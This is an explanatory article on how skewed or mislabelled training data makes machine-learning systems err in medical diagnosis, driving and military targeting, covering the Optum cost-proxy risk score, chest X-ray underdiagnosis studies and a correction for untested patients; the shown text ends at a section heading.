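# Biased training data in medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and military targeting: documented harms and remedies

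## How skewed data leads a model to wrong decisions

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from examples, called training data, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. A program that reads chest X-rays is trained on old X-rays, each labelled with the answer the program should give, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". A self-driving car's program is trained on video frames in which people have drawn boxes around the pedestrians. Armed forces train similar programs to find vehicles in drone footage or to pick out people who resemble known militants. The trained program, called a model, then outputs an answer for each new, unlabelled case.

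A model trained on skewed data tends to make mistakes about the people, places and situations that were scarce or mislabelled in that data. The usual term for this, "biased data", is too broad to be useful. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with two invented engineers. One notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men, and she reduces the problem by collecting more photographs of women. The other has a hiring model that rates women as poor candidates. Collecting more data on women doesn't help him, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings from the same assessors have the same slant.

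### How training works

A model contains adjustable numbers, sometimes billions. During training, a computer runs the examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the example's label, averages those errors, and adjusts the numbers slightly in whatever direction lowers the average. It repeats this many thousands of times. The technical name for this process is empirical risk minimisation, where "risk" means average error.

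That average has a structure. Call any set of people or situations whose results one counts separately a subgroup: children, snow scenes, patients over 60. As Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write it out, the overall error is a weighted average of the subgroup errors:

R = Σ p_g × R_g

Here p_g is subgroup g's share of the data and R_g is the average error within it. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, and an adjustment to the model would lower A's error by one percentage point and raise B's by eight. The overall average error changes by (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 8) = −0.1 points, so training favours the adjustment even though it makes the model less accurate for B.

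Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *BRIDGE the Gap* that each group's influence on a model during training is proportional to its share of the examples. In their data on the automated marking of school science tests, high-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the examples, so they had almost no influence on the model's threshold for a high score.

It is easy to read too much into the formula, though. It fixes the weight on a subgroup's error and leaves the size of that error open. Modern networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly, as Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, note, and when the training error is near zero for everybody there is little left to trade. The shortage then shows up on new cases. Rolf and colleagues model a subgroup's error on new cases as roughly

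R_g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g counts the examples from that subgroup, n counts all the examples, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. More examples from the subgroup shrink the first term. More examples from anyone at all shrink the second. No amount of data removes δ_g.

A model can do well on a rare subgroup if what it learns from everyone else carries over. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this by further training existing classifiers on datasets of fixed size, in which a given subgroup made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the data. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them. The researchers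 argue that a subgroup's share matters little unless the network already represents the two groups differently. A subgroup's share of the data can therefore give reason to suspect a problem, but someone still has to measure the model's error on that subgroup.

### Misses, false alarms and averages

Most classifiers output a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. The miss rate is the share of real cases that the system fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. For example, a hospital can send a sick patient home because of a miss, and a military can identify a civilian as a threat because of a false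 alarm.

Either rate can look respectable overall and be terrible for somebody. Take 1,000 sick patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and a model that misses 8% of A and 25% of B:

| | Sick patients | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 72 | 8% |
| Group B | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 97 | 9.7% |

A hospital that sees only the bottom row would conclude that the model misses about one sick patient in ten, but in group B it misses one in four. The same error formula now applies to the test data instead of the training data (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 25 = 9.7). Even if the model missed every sick patient in group B, its overall miss rate would be only 17.2%.

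Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network on about 179,000 chest X-rays to detect enlarged hearts. It classified 87% of the test images correctly, but most hearts are of normal size, and it found only 47% of the enlarged ones. When the results were split by recorded traits such as sex, race, age and X-ray angle, that share ranged from 39% to 60%. The researchers then used an algorithm to group images that neural networks represented similarly, and across the resulting 15 clusters the share ranged from 10% to 98%. In the worst cluster, largely heavy men, the network was right 89% of the time but missed about 90% of the enlarged hearts, give or take 10 percentage points. In the 98% cluster, it flagged nearly everyone, whether or not their hearts were enlarged.

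*Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) points out that when a condition is rare, a model can have a low average error and still miss a very high proportion of real cases, because those few cases add very little to the total error. Buyers seldom have the information to check for such failures. A review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

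### Five routes from data to error

Skewed data most plainly leads a model to wrong decisions when it contains too few examples of some group. ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs widely used to train image classifiers, drew about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in photographs from Pakistan or India. In medicine, Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) examined more than 70 studies that trained diagnostic algorithms on US patients and found that the data came overwhelmingly from California, Massachusetts and New York. Sampling people in proportion to their numbers does not always solve this, because a group that is 5% of the population will be 5% of a representative dataset, which may still be too few examples.

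Wrong labels can also lead a model to wrong decisions. Some are simple mistakes. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) describes a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease in a large public collection of chest X-rays. More often, the label is a proxy, something measurable used in place of something that nobody recorded. For example, arrests are used as a proxy for crime, and one hospital risk score used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was.

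Wrong labels do the most damage when they affect one group and the model can tell who belongs to it. Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy in medical image collections, then trained classifiers on the altered data. They also measured how easily a network could recognise the group from the image alone. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks recognised sex almost perfectly in chest X-rays (0.98 or more) but poorly in photographs of the retina (0.64). Accuracy fell when the group was easy to recognise, mainly for the mislabelled group. When the group was hard to recognise, the false labels caused no significant loss, because the model applied to everyone the rule it had learned mostly from correct labels.

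Unequal testing can skew training data in a subtler way. Hospital records hold a test result only if a clinician ordered the test, and developers commonly label untested patients as healthy because a model trained only on tested patients might be useless for everyone else. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes the feedback loop that can result. If clinicians test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of its sick members enter the data as healthy. The model then underestimates that group's risk, clinicians who rely on the model order even fewer tests for the group, and the next dataset is more skewed. No gap between the groups appears if they have the same features and the same risks, or if the skipped tests would have come back negative anyway.

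The differences in testing are real but modest, at least where researchers have looked. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, matching them on age, sex, complaint and urgency. In Boston, clinicians ordered a complete blood count in 63.0% of White patients' visits and 61.3% of Black patients', and blood cultures in 10.3% and 9.5%. They ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3% of visits) than for White patients (17.2%). The researchers could not calculate how these differences affect a model's accuracy, because nobody knows the true diagnoses of the people who went untested.

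The same problem can arise outside hospitals, wherever a biased decision determines who gets a label, as *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) observes. Intelligence work seems a strong candidate. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) describe a record of terrorist cells that is accurate about past targeting but skewed towards the places and groups that were under the most surveillance.

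Even when every label is correct, a model can fail by learning a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of what the label describes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. A common example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Drains are easy to spot and common in X-rays of collapsed lungs, so a model can score well by finding drains. It may then miss the patients who most need the software, those whose collapsed lung hasn't been treated, because they have no drain.

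Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of the other images did not. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and diagnosis matched, but only 0.23 where they didn't, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the mismatched images, it usually gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no collapsed lung than to one with a collapsed lung and no drain. Rescaling the scores separately for images with and without drains brought both figures to 0.73, so the network had also learned real signs of disease, but the drain had more influence on its original scores.

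Those datasets exaggerate the problem by design. For ordinary hospital images, Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier result of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. In their own test of a newer model, MedCLIP, the gap was smaller, with 0.840 against 0.812. Even this smaller gap is uncertain, because of five images they inspected by eye, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none. Testing at another hospital may not expose a shortcut either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that most of the performance of COVID-19 detection models came from shortcuts, some of which were also present in the outside test data.

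The last mechanism is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes an image classifier whose false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 30% when researchers tested it on older trauma patients, while its miss rate stayed at about 15%. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that the large driving datasets consist mainly of clear daytime scenes, so a car's detector gets little training on fog, snow and night. Blanchard and Bruun give the military example of a threat-detection tool trained on rural data and then used in a city. The performance of detectors in Project Maven, a US military programme, collapsed in much the same way outside the desert. Not every shift does harm. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts,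 leaves out several because standard models still performed well on them.

### When more data does not help

Collecting more examples often helps when there are too few, but it does not correct wrong labels. Suppose the records list a random quarter of group B's sick patients as healthy, and the model can recognise group B from the image. As the model trains on more records with this fault, its score for a patient in B approaches the frequency of the label "sick" among similar patients, which is 0.75 times the true risk. A patient in B with a 60% chance of disease would eventually get a score of 0.45 and, if the threshold is 0.5, be sent home.

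Testing may not catch faulty labels, because test sets usually get their labels the same way. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this a "biased ruler", because an audit that uses such labels measures the gap between groups incorrectly. It makes sense to work out which fault is present before spending money on a fix. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a statistical test for this in health records. The result points either to collecting more data from the disadvantaged group or to choosing a different label.

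### Training data and operating data

The problems described above lie in the training data, the examples from which a model learns. A system in use also processes operating data, such as a live camera feed, a patient's latest readings or a database of targets. Errors in operating data also cause wrong decisions, which can look the same to an outside observer as those caused by skewed training data.

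Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, sometimes fail to show that a patient's oxygen is low. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that this is three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. A model that relies on these readings will underestimate how ill some of those patients are, however good its training data was. Similarly, a targeting system that uses an out-of-date list of buildings can select a school that used to be a barracks. Someone has to correct the list, because retraining the system would not prevent the error.

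### Skew and injustice

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish two meanings of "bias" that people confuse, one neutral and one value-laden. In the neutral sense, a system is biased if it is skewed towards some setting or feature. For example, a self-driving car trained on London data will perform better in London, which may be just what its makers wanted. In the value-laden sense, bias is unfair treatment of people based on characteristics such as race, gender or class.

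Skew and injustice can occur separately. A pedestrian detector that fails in snow is skewed and dangerous without being unfair to any social group. A dataset can match the world exactly and still pass on an injustice that exists there, as the surveillance record does. Statistics can show that data is skewed, but whether the skew is unjust depends on a judgement about which differences between groups a model may legitimately use. Jones and Glocker argue that every method for measuring or removing bias contains such a judgement, whether or not its users notice.

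### Three standards of evidence

Claims that biased data has harmed people rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. The weakest evidence of harm, and by far the easiest to get, is a difference in error rates that researchers measure on stored examples. The enlarged-heart figures are an example. They show how the network would affect patients if a hospital relied on it, but no patient was harmed in the research.

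A deployed failure is an error a system makes in use on real patients, roads or battlefields. It is harder to document because someone outside the developer has to see what the system did and learn what the right answer was, and hospitals, car makers and armies all have reasons to keep those records private.

A traced injury is an injury or death that investigators have shown to result from a system's data. They must show that the system erred, that the error came from its data and not from a broken sensor or a badly chosen threshold, that a person or machine acted on the error, and that a correct output would have led to a different result. When a person made the decision, the hardest part is often establishing how much the output influenced it. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, but a doctor or an officer might also have made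 the same mistake unaided.

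## A hospital risk score that used cost in place of illness

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems extra support such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and find those who most need help. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used product's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical and insurance records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

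The researchers did not name the product, but PBS, in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Impact Pro allocated care and did not diagnose anyone. A patient with a low score kept the same doctor and the same diagnoses but was less likely to get the extra help. The fault was in the label, though, and diagnostic models often get their labels from the same kinds of records.

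### What the score predicted

The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the total amount spent on the patient's care in the following year, so a "high-risk" patient was one whose care was likely to be expensive. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

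Sicker people receive more care on average, insurers record spending precisely, and one purpose of the programme was to save money, so cost was a reasonable choice on its face. But spending also depends on how much care a patient manages to get. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less after adjusting for which illnesses they had. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

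Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest several other causes, including trouble with transport or childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. How much each cause contributes is unknown.

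As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the inputs included the previous year's treatments and costs, which reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

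They also compared laboratory results and vital signs, which show how severe an illness is and not just whether a doctor has recorded it. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the gap in blood sugar a 30% difference. Both figures are projections. The researchers did not follow what happened to the patients who missed out, and nobody has traced a death to the score.

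The researchers simulated a programme without the gap to see how many places it affected. They replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software could know in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for a repaired product.

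### Why an accuracy check would have passed it

Judged on what it was trained to predict, the software worked well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If R is the score, C the following year's cost and H the number of chronic conditions, and E[ ] means "the average of", the findings were:

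E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

A score is calibrated across groups if the same score corresponds to the same average outcome in each group. This score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness. Subgroup testing, which reports results separately for each group, would have missed the problem if the testers had measured cost.

The bias was not obvious from the average scores. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the software was giving them enough priority. Their average costs were about 12% higher, but they had 58% more active illnesses.

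The industry's own tests had the same flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost was a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people used. To find the problem, the check would have had to examine whether use of care was an acceptable substitute for need.

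Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

### What happened when the label changed

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

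| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Having the score predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's total spending, which matters if the aim is to cut costs but much less if the aim is to help the sickest.

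The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and training process stayed the same, so this is unusually strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

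In public, however, Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to choose patients, as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Hospitals are supposed to consider other information alongside the score, but the enrolment figures suggest that doing so made little difference at the hospital in the study.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune article *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The published paper describes plans to put an improved label into a future version. There does not seem to be a public record of whether that version reached hospitals or how New York's investigation ended.

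The health news site STAT found a similar problem in several other algorithms used at hospitals across the country, according to a summary by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020). Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) worked with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and report in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that they found biased algorithms throughout the health system.

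### When only tested patients have a true label

A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients get less care, some of their illnesses will be missing from the count, and a model trained on it will still underestimate their needs.

A developer building a diagnostic model can also end up using a proxy for illness. For example, common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rely on laboratory tests, including a blood culture, which is a test for bacteria in the blood. If the developer trains a model on records that use such a definition, the label "no sepsis" covers both patients who tested negative and patients whom nobody tested.

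Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues have studied this problem in detail. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, distinguish a difference in overall testing rates from undertesting, which is a difference between patients at equal risk. If P₀(t|r) and P₁(t|r) are the chances that patients with risk r in groups 0 and 1 get a test, group 1 is undertested when:

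∫ max(0, P₀(t|r) − P₁(t|r)) dr > 0

The integral adds up the shortfall in group 1's testing over every level of risk. Two groups can have the same overall testing rate even though one is undertested, for example if that group is sicker and should get more tests.

This is hard to measure in real hospitals because nobody knows each patient's true risk. In their comparison of emergency visits in Boston and Ann Arbor, Chang and colleagues matched similar visits instead. They measured urgency by the triage score, a rating a nurse usually gives on arrival. They dropped visits without a match, which left 94,320 in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

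Matching removed most of the raw difference. In Boston, White patients had a complete blood count 9.1 percentage points more often than Black patients before matching and 1.7 points more often afterwards. In Ann Arbor, the gaps after matching were 2.0 points for blood counts, 1.9 for metabolic panels (a set of routine blood chemistry tests) and 0.7 for blood cultures. Doctors in both cities ordered troponin tests more often for Black patients.

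Matching patients on triage scores could hide part of the gap in testing. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* cites several studies in which Black patients got less urgent scores than White patients with the same main symptom. But Chang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis without the triage scores. A harder problem is that a gap does not show which group got the right amount of testing. White patients may have had unnecessary tests, in which case testing Black patients less would have left few illnesses undetected.

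There is some independent support for a gap. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that, among patients sent home, emergency departments did less diagnostic testing on Black patients than on White patients. It found no such difference among patients admitted to hospital.

### A correction for untested patients

Training only on tested patients would avoid the false labels but discard much of the data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* proposes a way to keep all patients in the training data.

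The method starts with two models. The first, trained on tested patients, estimates the chance that a patient has the disease. The second estimates the chance that doctors would test the patient, and only this model uses race. Tested patients keep their real results, and each untested patient gets the first model's estimate as a provisional label, such as 0.6 instead of "healthy". The computer then retrains the disease model on all the patients, updates the provisional labels, and repeats until the estimates settle.

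During retraining, the computer minimises this quantity, summed over patients:

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

L penalizes disagreement between a label and an estimate. Q is the provisional label (or the real result), ŷ is the new estimate of disease, ỹ is the label in the original records, and t̂ is the estimated chance of a test. The first term keeps the new estimate close to the provisional label. The second compares the label in the original records with the chance that those records show a positive result, which is the chance of disease multiplied by the chance of a test.

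Suppose two untested patients each have an estimated 60% chance of sepsis, and doctors test 90% of patients like the first but only 10% of patients like the second. The chance of a positive result in the records is then 54% for the first patient and 6% for the second. The lack of a positive result is stronger evidence against sepsis when one was likely to appear, so retraining lowers the first patient's estimate but hardly changes the second's. Patients from an undertested group are therefore less likely to have their risk marked down just because nobody tested them.

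The researchers checked the method on the records of 5,301 Black and White patients from a Boston hospital. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct. They then simulated doctors who tested one racial group more than the other, relabelled the patients left untested in the simulation as healthy, and trained models on the altered records.

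*Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024) reports a simulation in which doctors tested one group 1.5 times as often as the other. The corrected model had a median AUROC of 0.620, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels and 0.593 for the best alternative method. Without the correction, the model did worse than random guessing. The correction thus recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the missing labels, but even the model trained on the true labels was poor at this task.

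The correction was less successful at making the model equally accurate for both groups. Three of the eight alternatives left a smaller accuracy gap between Black and White patients, although one of the three was useless as a predictor. In a separate test on simulated patients, the correction raised the median AUROC from 0.657 to 0.787 and left the smallest gap of any method, but training only on tested patients raised the AUROC further, to 0.815. When the simulated doctors tested very few people, every method left a large gap.

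The method also assumes that, among patients whose other features are the same, group membership affects who gets tested but not who is ill. That may not hold for heart attacks, for instance, because their symptoms can differ between women and men. The method also provides no information about patients whom doctors never test. A hospital with a real testing gap could not repeat the researchers' check on its own records, because it would lack the test results the check requires. The researchers recommend running any such model alongside doctors' own decisions before relying on it.

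## Chest X-ray models that miss disease in some groups

Some hospitals use software to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists see the most urgent ones first. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which this sorting cut the average wait for a report from 11.2 days to 2.7. But a sick patient whom the software misclassifies as healthy goes to the back of the queue.

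In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that their models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for those on low incomes. Researchers still disagree about why.

### Counting sick patients declared healthy

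The X-rays came from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston; CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital; and ChestX-ray14, from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Together they hold 707,626 images. The team trained a standard network on each collection and another on all three combined. Each network scored images for every disease on its list and for "no finding", meaning the image shows none of those diseases.

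A subgroup's underdiagnosis rate was

P(Ŷ = 1 | s, Y = 0)

Here s is the subgroup, Y is 1 if the image's label is "no finding", and Ŷ is 1 if the model's output is "no finding". The formula gives the share of the subgroup's sick patients whom the model classifies as healthy. The paper calls this a false-positive rate because "no finding" is the positive class, but it is the rate at which the model misses disease.

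The team had data on race and insurance only for the Boston collection. The rates there were often higher still for people in two of the affected groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates at Stanford, but at the NIH the highest rates were among men and people over 80. Only 37 of the test images from the over-80s at the NIH were labelled "no finding", and the hospital admits only people with an illness its researchers are studying.

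The groups with the highest rates of underdiagnosis also tended to have the lowest rates of overdiagnosis, in which a model declares a healthy patient sick. Random errors would have raised both rates, so the team concluded that the models were selectively declaring patients in these groups healthy.

The groups rank differently when compared by the share of patients cleared by the model who are in fact ill. That share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger people than for older people, because fewer of them were ill to begin with. An all-clear is therefore more likely to be correct for a young woman than for an old man, even though a young woman who is ill is more likely to be wrongly cleared.

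### Race in the image

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally assumed nobody could do. The networks had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 (0.5 is guessing), even on images from hospitals they had not trained on.

The researchers couldn't find out how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Networks could still recognise race after the researchers filtered out everything but the finest detail, leaving images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. They could also usually recognise it from one ninth of the picture.

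Race could therefore act as a shortcut, as in Jones and Glocker's relabelling experiment. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, a network that detects race can fit its training labels better by raising the "no finding" score for those patients.

A network that can learn race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained only to detect disease also contain information about race, which is stronger evidence, but not proof, that they use it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a more direct check by measuring whether the gap between groups grows as a model encodes a trait such as race more strongly. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they found no new gaps in diagnosis.

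Race is also easier to recognise in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasounds, including at other hospitals, but predicted race much less well. Their predictions of race seemed to rely on other things that differed between the groups.

### Expert accuracy with wider gaps

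If faulty disease labels cause the gaps, a model trained without such labels might avoid these gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one called CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with the radiologists' reports on them. To check for pneumonia, CheXzero compares the image with two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and measures which matches better.

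The researchers ran CheXzero on the three collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used, plus PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. They also compared it with three radiologists on 666 test images from CheXpert. CheXzero did about as well as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, 0.919 for lung opacity (an abnormal pale area) and 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (widening of the central part of the chest, which holds the heart).

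CheXzero's miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, especially between White men and Black women. In the Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly labeled sick patients healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate for women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points from the rate for women over 80.

Yang and colleagues could test CheXzero more broadly on PadChest because physicians had labelled 39,053 of its images for a long list of findings. They selected 48 findings that appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected reasonably well. Miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of the 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80 for 45 of them.

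The researchers also tested whether CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray contained information about the patient. They trained a simple classifier on that representation and tried it on 480 images, balanced by age, sex and race. It recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists did little better than guessing. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it was trained for the task and the radiologists were not.

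Training without disease labels did not reliably narrow the gaps. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional network of similar accuracy on the Boston images, but generally larger ones on the other four collections. CheXzero may also have picked up the doctors' biases from their reports.

### What the statistics can support

Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values from 666 X-rays. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, they give p = 1.28 × 10⁻¹³¹ for the claim that CheXzero's gap between the sexes was wider than the radiologists'. For the gap between White men and Black women, they give p = 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶.

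The explanation is almost certainly how the researchers calculated them. They used a rank-sum test, which compares two lists of values. But each gap in miss rates is calculated from a whole test set, so 666 images yield one gap for the model and one for the radiologists' average. The only long lists of gaps that the methods describe come from bootstrap resampling, in which a computer draws 666 images at random from the same 666, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It does this 1,000 times. The paper does not state that the test compared these resampled gaps, but it is hard to see what else it could have compared.

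Resamples are useful for estimating how uncertain a gap is, but they are not independent patients. Using 10,000 instead of 1,000 would make the p-values far smaller without adding any X-rays. These p-values are therefore not evidence that the gaps are real, though they may well be.

The most striking comparison probably uses very few patients. About 5% of CheXpert's images show Black patients, and about 40% show women. If the 666 test images have the same make-up, only about 15 show Black women, and only those with the disease count towards a miss rate.

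The Spanish results have a similar weakness. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, which appeared in 102 images. Yang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points. That looks much too narrow, because if half of the 102 images were of women, sampling error would extend the interval roughly 12 to 19 points on either side of the estimate.

Chance could also account for some of the 31 findings with a gap above 5 points. If a finding appears in 51 men and 51 women, and the model's true miss rate is 30% for both, the measured miss rates would still differ by more than 5 points over half the time. Chance gaps of that size are much less common for findings with thousands of images, but each finding counts equally toward the total of 31.

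For tracheostomy tubes, which help patients breathe through an opening in the neck, the gap between the younger and older age groups was 100 points, meaning CheXzero missed every tube in one group and none in the other. The tubes appeared in 163 images across all ages. PadChest has few young adults, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most patients in the part of PadChest it examined were over 65. If the images with tubes had the same age distribution as the whole collection, about 14 would show people aged 18 to 40 and 38 would show people over 80. A tube is also not a disease, and the patient's doctors already know it is there.

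Even the very large collections contain less evidence than their size suggests, because the same people appear repeatedly. The Boston data has nearly six images per patient. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled the race labels among patients at random, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a statistically significant gap in false-alarm rates 52% of the time. When the researchers resampled whole patients instead, the figure was 5%, the rate expected by chance.

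### Noisy labels and a different mix of disease

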